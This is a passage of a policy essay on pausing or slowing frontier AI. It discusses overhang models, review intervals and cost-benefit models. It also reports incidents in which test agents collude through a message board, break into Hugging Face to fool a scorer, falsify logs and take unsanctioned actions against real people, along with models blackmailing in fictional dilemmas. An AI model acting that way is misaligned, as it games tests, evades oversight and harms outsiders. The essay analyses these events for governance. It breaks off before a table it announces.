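
Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm, to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies limit who has access to powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. The office firm is more resilient if its bank caps transfers and the clerk phones new suppliers. Those precautions work regardless of which AI model a forger uses, if any.

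Nonproliferation, by contrast, can fail all at once. If a thief copies a restricted model, a society that relied on the restriction has little else to protect it. Concentrating the market also leaves more products sharing the same few models and their flaws, much as worms in the 2000s could spread through so many computers because they all ran Windows.

In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were free for anyone to use, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, fearing it would help criminals. It later dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For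 AI, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids.

Biology is the hardest case for this approach. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI helps biological attackers more than defenders. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply. Defenders are short of factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that attackers need materials and equipment too, and that governments can intervene there. Both sides want DNA screening, so they disagree mainly about whether the defenses will be ready in time.

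The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and downloadable models trail the frontier by about eight months, so restricting the best American models would delay the spread of their capabilities by only months. Defenders can use that time to repair software, which makes a short delay more useful than the contrast between restrictions and resilience suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run, and that the US government has done far too little to build resilience.

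Resilience helps least against an AI system that nobody can control, the danger that most worries supporters of a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favor, such as promoting competition through downloadable models, could make such a system harder to contain. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

### Who would run the slowdown

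Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei sincerely believes what he wrote in September, but objects that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Anthropic already does much of the testing that Amodei wants the government to require, so its competitors would have to change more under a mandate.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without a government behind them. An evaluator at Anthropic works beside people whose entry-level salaries are around $400,000. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for a job there. If she earns as much as they do, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company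 whose accounts it audited before both collapsed.

Other critics object to who gets to use the best models during a slowdown. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who suggests that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. A rival could use the model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to the rival, so Howard is wrong that the frontier would by definition stop advancing. The rule would still spread power more evenly, which Anthropic's 14-day wait does not do. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement and offers the idea as a challenge to companies that say they want to slow it.

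These are objections to companies running a slowdown, and they are much weaker if a government runs it. Karpf wants more regulation and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could enforce existing law more aggressively. OpenAI agrees in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Amodei's November plan would also put limits into law, though Anthropic's leaked bill shows that companies will try to write that law themselves.

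Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on its design. If every company has to stop where it is, the ranking stays the same and the leader keeps selling the best product, so a company that wanted a slowdown purely to protect its position would ask for this kind of freeze. If the rule only caps the most powerful models, followers can catch up, and AI Impacts lists this loss of the leaders' advantage among the drawbacks of capping training compute.

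### One brake for every use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk can vary more within a field than between fields. An insurer's use of AI to read scanned forms is fairly harmless, but its use of AI to decide whom to insure is not. A general slowdown delays improvements to both. The office firm would also have to wait for a model that reads smudged invoices better. A limit on payments to new suppliers would do more than the slowdown to prevent fraud, and the firm could set one immediately.

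This argument is persuasive for fraud and unfair decisions. But the same frontier model can both read invoices and break into computers, and someone who steals a copy can ignore any rule about its use. A rule about customers' uses also would not cover automated AI research inside the developer. The argument is therefore a reason not to slow everything, but it does not settle whether to slow automated AI research.

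### Whether self-improvement justifies slowing down

Fist and colleagues examine three claims behind the employees' letter of July 2026: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

Fist and colleagues find reasonable support for the claim about automation. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in about a week, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. In August the evidence that automation had already sped up AI progress was mixed, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic strengthened it. Fist and colleagues consider the other two claims plausible but hard to measure.

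They conclude that automation justifies preparing for a slowdown but not yet starting one. Under their version of pacing, experts would work out in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, it would have incentives to shift chips and staff toward serving customers, making models safer or building society's defenses. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

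Their 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting even if the danger never arrives. They fall into seven areas.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Congress requires companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research |
| Government expertise | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI |
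| Risk guidelines | CAISI drafts thresholds and the response to crossing them |
| Verification | Researchers build tools to check what a data center's chips are doing, and win prizes for cheating on mock agreements undetected |
| Resilience | AI finds and repairs flaws in widely used software; $80 million a year pays for early warning of new pathogens |
| The US lead | Tighter controls on chip exports, better protection against theft, more electricity and data centers |
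| International cooperation | The US and China draft joint guidelines and prepare to verify them |

Verification may matter most, because a government that can't tell dangerous research from ordinary work has to stop both. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. The Institute for Progress warns that without better verification tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

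*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026), similarly argues that the government should avoid overregulating now and build its ability to regulate well later. The obvious weakness of both plans is that they rely on the US government to prepare in time, which Kapoor and Narayanan say it does badly.

The US administration is wary of going even that far. Bloomberg reported that on November 19, 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he had accepted "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. The administration has already restricted the release of some frontier models. Fist and colleagues offer the best reply to its general objection to regulation. They argue that after a serious incident, public pressure may push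 a government that has prepared nothing into much cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

### What happens when a pause ends

Some opponents argue that a pause could make AI more dangerous by making later progress more sudden. If developers stop training while chips keep improving and being produced, a gap, or "overhang", grows between the models developers are allowed to build and the ones they could build. They may close that gap quickly once the pause ends.

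The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's usable compute grew at that rate during a two-year pause on training, the developer would restart with 6.25 times as much compute as it had when it stopped (2.5 × 2.5).

Six times the compute does not mean six times the progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose research speeds up with the square root of its compute. On that assumption, research restarts at √6.25 = 2.5 times its old speed. The time *s*, in years, that the developer then needs to make the progress it would otherwise have made during the pause follows from

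2.5 × (2.5<sup>*s*/2</sup> − 1) = 2.5 − 1

The left side is proportional to the research done in the *s* years after the restart, and the right side to the research the pause prevented. Solving for *s* gives about 1.03 years. The developer therefore makes two years of progress in about one year, and about three years after the pause began, it is where it would have been after two years without a pause. Better models may speed up research, but that doesn't change the result, because the developer gets the same help at each stage whether or not it paused.

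Limits on chips or a gradual restart would soften the rebound. The table is based on the same formula and on the assumption that available compute grows 2.5-fold a year after the pause in every case.

| During and after the pause | Compute in use at restart | Research speed at restart | Time to make two years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, with no limit afterwards | 6.25 times | 2.5 times | 12 months |
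| Chip limits hold growth to 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 18 months |
| Chip limits stop growth entirely | Unchanged | Unchanged | 24 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, but a cap rises from the old level to the full amount over two years | Unchanged | Unchanged | 18 months |

A gradual restart needs no control over chip production, but someone has to enforce the cap while unused chips sit in data centers. Developers would have a strong incentive to get the cap lifted early.

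Continued safety work changes how dangerous the rebound is, but not necessarily how fast it is. Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. A one-year pause at the start, with no safety progress, lowers that chance by about five percentage points, because the developer restarts with more compute and so spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer spends the year running a model that is already dangerous.

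If the developer moves its research compute to safety during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by 21 to 68 points, depending on how Gan models safety research. The range matters more than any single figure in it because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments. If safety research achieves nothing, even a slowdown can raise the risk. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety then raise it by about five points, and its delay on using new models for research raises it by about 17.

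Gan's favorable result for an early pause also assumes that doubling the speed of progress doubles the risk per month but halves the number of months, leaving the total risk unchanged. People who worry about overhang think the monthly risk would more than double, because developers and governments would have less time to notice problems between models. If they are right, the rebound after a pause could cancel its benefit.

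The calculation also omits other factors. Epoch's 2.5-fold figure covers new capacity worldwide, which may not match any one developer's total. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, which would multiply it by 4.8 in two years, and expects growth to slow as projects get larger. Developers also learn from each training run how to do a bigger one, so a developer that skipped two generations might waste much of its new compute. Better methods discovered during the pause would instead strengthen the case against it, as would cheating by a rival. In one scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), growing compute cuts the time a rival needs to reach the paused frontier from 12 months to under six after two years.

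There is little historical evidence that progress normally rebounds after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a 2023 study of several hundred graphs of technological progress, found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose very quickly once cars could use jet engines developed for aircraft in the meantime. Bans tend to outlast their planned end or be replaced by other rules, and investors and skilled staff move elsewhere while a ban is in force.

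The study also suggests that pausing AI would reduce demand for chips and slow their improvement. This effect is less likely if the pause covers only training, because companies would still need chips to serve more than a billion users. An overhang is therefore a real possibility for AI, even without a clear precedent. But it requires a limit that ends suddenly, and the people who write the limit can decide how it ends.

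## Whether adaptive rules can react in time

A pause can end too suddenly, but an adaptive rule can change too late. Adaptive governance prevents a harm only if people or software can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>irreversible</sub>

Suppose the office agent pays a forger $4,800 at 10 a.m., and the bank can recall the transfer until 4 p.m. A monitor flags the payment within five minutes, the clerk sees the alert two hours later, and her call to the bank takes ten minutes. The firm gets its money back with almost four hours to spare. If she looks at payments only on Fridays, the money is gone. The firm could have her check alerts sooner, or it could hold payments to new accounts for a day to give her more time to notice. A slowdown is like the second option, because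 it may give people more time to react without making them any faster.

A data leak leaves much less time. Once the agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, the firm can never be sure of recovering every copy, so the check has to happen before the email goes out. Leaked passwords are a partial exception, because the firm may be able to change them before someone uses them.

The damage from a spreading cyberattack grows while people decide how to respond. If the number of hijacked computers doubles every hour, responders who take five hours face 32 times as many as at the start.

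### How much changes between reviews

The same arithmetic applies to scheduled reviews. If a quantity doubles every *D* months and reviews are *R* months apart, it grows between reviews by a factor of

2<sup>*R*/*D*</sup>

AI models have quickly become better at choosing good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. The study measured efficiency by comparing how much computing time each model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months).

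| Time between reviews | Growth if efficiency doubles every 3 months | Growth across the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.4 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.3 to 12 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 5 to 133 times |

TasteVal measures one ability, choosing experiments efficiently, on small tasks with clear scores. It does not measure risk, so a 16-fold gain in efficiency does not mean a model is 16 times as dangerous. It also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that none contained a new method. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months. At that rate, less than one doubling would occur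 between yearly reviews.

The formula is therefore only as useful as the value of *D*, and for most dangerous abilities nobody has measured it.

Reviews also take time. METR started its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on August 12 and published it on November 5. An ability that doubles every three months would have grown about 1.9-fold in that time, so some of the evidence would have been out of date by publication.

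### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best public evidence on whether review schedules need to be shorter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

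The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

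If progress is 1.9 times as fast, a company that reviewed its controls every six months would have to review them about every three months to cover the same amount of change each time. Across METR's alternative analyses, the new interval ranges from two to five and a half months.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem for triggers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, and an estimate between 1.5 and 2.8 doesn't show whether the company has reached it. A rule that took effect when the top of the range passed two would already apply, but one that waited for the bottom to pass two would not. Whoever writes the trigger has to choose between these rules, and so decides who bears the burden of proof.

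Outsiders had less information than Anthropic did. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Outsiders also can't see most of METR's best evidence, because Anthropic redacted it.

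The models that METR suspected had already crossed the early warning threshold dated from July 15, almost four months before Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. A rule whose trigger takes months to interpret is not much faster than a scheduled review.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the finding to mean that "[w]e are running out of time" and describes stopping the labs as one possible response. Someone who favors adaptive rules could answer that an outside evaluator spotted the change while there was still time to act. The data support both readings because they measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models on tasks with clear answers, but not how close those models are to being uncontrollable.

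### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows a more direct test, because investigators have reconstructed much of it hour by hour. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents were meant to work alone, without internet access.

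No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in those messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it,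 although they recognized that it was outside their task.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

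People at OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Exchanged messages through the shared service and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
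| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI got an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

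The June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so OpenAI had detected a serious problem in time, but it failed to act on it when staff decided to let the test continue. Even after the service failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

Once the break-in started, defenders had little time to react. Agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the message board within 26 minutes of first exposing them. They went from running code on one part of its systems to administrator-level access across several in under 13 hours, and downloaded private source code about 44 hours after the first exposure. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and took about two days to cut them off.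 The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came more than eight days after the first exposure.

OpenAI then took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, the agents gained more control of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

#### Monitoring after the attack

OpenAI's new monitoring rules allow up to an hour between the first flag and a pause. An hour would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing Hugging Face's credentials, but fast enough to stop most of what followed. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and the next attack may look different. The change in default matters more than the speed, because under the new rule the staff who looked at the June alert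 could have kept the test running only by showing that the alert was false.

Monitoring also needs records that agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though every case it saw was a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. Because METR found altered output in the transcripts themselves, that statement is reassuring only if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record. The agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have caught them early, but a more careful agent might not reveal its plans there.

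#### What the attack means for tiers and pauses

A tier system that focused on public products would have missed the main model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few employees used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits made the attack more likely. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running models with the instructions and software from its public products could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The same model can therefore belong in very different tiers depending on the setup it runs in, and a test with safeguards turned off needs stricter isolation than a product. Rating each agent separately would also have missed the danger, because the agents achieved things together that none was likely to manage alone.

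The attack is evidence against a pause with weak restart conditions. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. It would have been better to restart only once a determined tester could find no way for agents to communicate or get out.

Halting public releases would not have prevented the attack. Halting training might have, because OpenAI found that the main model probed its surroundings more as training progressed. But halting only the hacking tests in June would probably have been enough.

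OpenAI stopped far more afterwards. It blocked the hacking test and, by July 23, shut down all work involving the main model's family except one version, which it found and shut down six days later. It ended training of the main model on July 25, in addition to the wider pause in training described earlier. It also began building tools to halt tests by model, agent or task, and set out to define which kinds of behavior require escalation and who can order a stop.

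Supporters of adaptive governance can point out that OpenAI changed its rules within weeks, using evidence it could not have had before. Those who favor a pause can reply that the company missed warnings in May, June and early July, and that agents with a more harmful goal would have had just as much time to act.

Explaining an incident takes much longer than stopping it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, because researchers would have to trace the behavior back to particular training runs. METR's inquiry did not cover the causes in training or OpenAI's response. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require independent investigations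 of incidents above a set severity. If developers had to wait for such an investigation before restarting the affected work, many incidents would lead to pauses of a month or more.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, had a similar problem in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs.

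Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but detection took up to three days because nobody had built monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. During that time, only people outside AISI could have stopped the agent from reaching its targets.

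AISI also describes a failure of periodic review. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. Requiring a new decision whenever a more capable model arrived would have been safer than a review on a fixed date.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. Some agents had also received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going beyond its limits, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. At first AISI could not tell whether the agents understood that their targets were real. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, it replayed the scenario and told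 the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although newer Claude models attacked less.

Developers have found other cases by searching old records. Anthropic identified four in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was online because of a configuration error. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as serious. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar error in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test. These searches help companies fix their tests, but they come too late to protect the first target.

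Opponents of a general pause can argue that testing worked, since it revealed dangerous behavior while the usual safeguards were off and led to better controls. Supporters can reply that testing has itself become dangerous, so continuing to build models and relying on tests to find their faults is riskier than it sounds. Both points are right, and they support a narrower rule than either side's policy. Developers and government testers should not run a new model with its safeguards off until they have shown that they can contain the model and stop it quickly. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on alert people rather than on a barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

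## Whether the time gained is worth its cost

Securing a test before running it might delay a new model by a few weeks. A general slowdown could delay every better model by a year or more, so it needs a larger benefit to justify it. Whether it is justified depends on how much the extra time would lower the risk, and whether that reduction is worth delaying the benefits of better models.

### What safety researchers could do with more time

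In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also included good reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training (85 million tokens), it fell to about 1%.

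A different kind of training did as well with 3 million tokens. It used conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so Claude has no decision of its own to make. This training also improved Claude's behavior in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not, so it risks hiding a problem without solving it.

The experiments mostly used models that were no longer Anthropic's best, which supports Amodei's claim that researchers could make good use of extra time with current models. But Kutasov and colleagues also describe a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training carried over poorly. Training it on dilemmas like those in the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. AISI's hacking test in July also suggests that such training can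 carry over poorly. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in that test, even though Anthropic had presumably trained it with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, as it had every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Both findings can support a slowdown. If some training carries over to new situations, researchers could use more time to extend a promising method, and if much of it does not, companies need more time before they can rely on it. Because this argument works whether the training succeeds or fails, it can't be used to judge how useful the time would be. Evidence that safety methods keep up with new models anyway, or that researchers can study the remaining problems only in more capable models, would count against a slowdown. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how well their methods work as models grow.

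Neither finding shows how much risk a year would remove. A fall from 22% to 1% in a few fictional scenarios does not mean the chance of a catastrophe fell by the same proportion. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would do harm. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They made this progress without a slowdown, so the relevant comparison is between a model released on schedule and the same model released after another year of safety work.

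### What people lose by waiting

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year.

That is roughly the most deaths a year's delay could cause, and the true number would probably be far lower. People would keep using today's models during a slowdown, and new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials. But if better AI would have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths.

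A delay only postpones most other benefits. If the office firm gets a better payment agent in 2028 instead of 2027, it loses one year's use of it. But a patient who dies during that year loses everything the cure would have given her. Old and sick people therefore have the most to lose from a delay, while young, healthy people lose less by waiting for a safer system.

### Adopting gradually when harm is hard to reverse

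Three formal models weigh such losses against the risk of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come. If it does, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. In their main example, an industry should switch when

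*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [*Q*<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is output with the new technology minus output with the old. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. This loss depends on the probability that the technology is disastrous (μ, initially 20%), the rate at which a disaster would arrive (λ, 5% a year) and the chance that an industry can't switch back (η, 50%). The damage, δ, ranges from one to five times the industry's output. The old technology grows at *g*<sub>O</sub>, or 2% a year, the new one grows at *g*<sub>N</sub>, and society discounts the future at ρ, or 4% a year.

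Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology in the safest industries first and in the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. When that damage grows almost as fast as society discounts the future, permanent damage becomes enormous in today's terms, while a few years' delay takes only a little from an equally enormous benefit. In an industry where the damage would be five times output, the inequality rules out switching for about nine years at 2.6% growth, however good the technology already is, and for 50 years at 3.8%.

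These long delays depend on harm being hard to reverse. If every industry could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The delays also depend on how much better the new technology is at the start. In the example it begins no better than the old one, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. If it began more than 25% better, the safest industries should switch at once.

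Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that society learns about the danger just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If opponents of a slowdown are right that people learn mostly through use, society would learn much less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn to use a technology safely by adopting it early, but leave that case for future work.

Even if we accept its assumptions, the model supports slow deployment more than slow development. It assumes that the technology keeps improving on schedule while industries wait to adopt it, and that it can harm only the industries that have adopted it. But a dangerous AI system inside an AI company could do harm before any industry adopts it.

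### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Each year, the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should go ahead.

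As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because 1% × 10 equals the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off.

| How extra wealth affects well-being | Yearly extinction risk | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
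|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Gains shrink quickly toward a ceiling | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Either of these | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

The same AI can therefore justify a one-in-three chance of extinction or a one-in-25 chance, depending on the shape of a curve that nobody can observe for such extreme wealth. In the second row, even infinite wealth would make people only a sixth better off than they are today, so they should not risk much for it. The third row shows how sensitive the answer is to the yearly risk. At 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and people should never run the AI.

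Jones finds one important exception. Large risks can be acceptable even to cautious people if AI also makes people live longer, because that benefit is in the same units as the danger and its value does not shrink as people get richer.

In this model, waiting does not change the yearly risk, so it is better suited to deciding whether to use a dangerous AI than whether to delay it. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the original results and found that the corrected results support a pause in some cases.

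*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. For comparison, an early draft by Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. At $100,000 per person, a delay that removed one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth a full year's output. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified in most of the scenarios considered, without counting future generations. But that is an argument for spending, and a delay is worth less if money can make AI safer without one.

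### Launching sooner to save people now alive

Bostrom reaches the conclusion least favorable to long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and he counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

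(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk up to 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting may be better than either option if safety research continues in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at *p* and safety work removes a fraction *s* of what remains each year. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *s*)

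Here *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before the launch, and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful one. If *t* is negative, people should launch at once. Roughly speaking, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, so the launch has to become safer by enough to make up for those deaths. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

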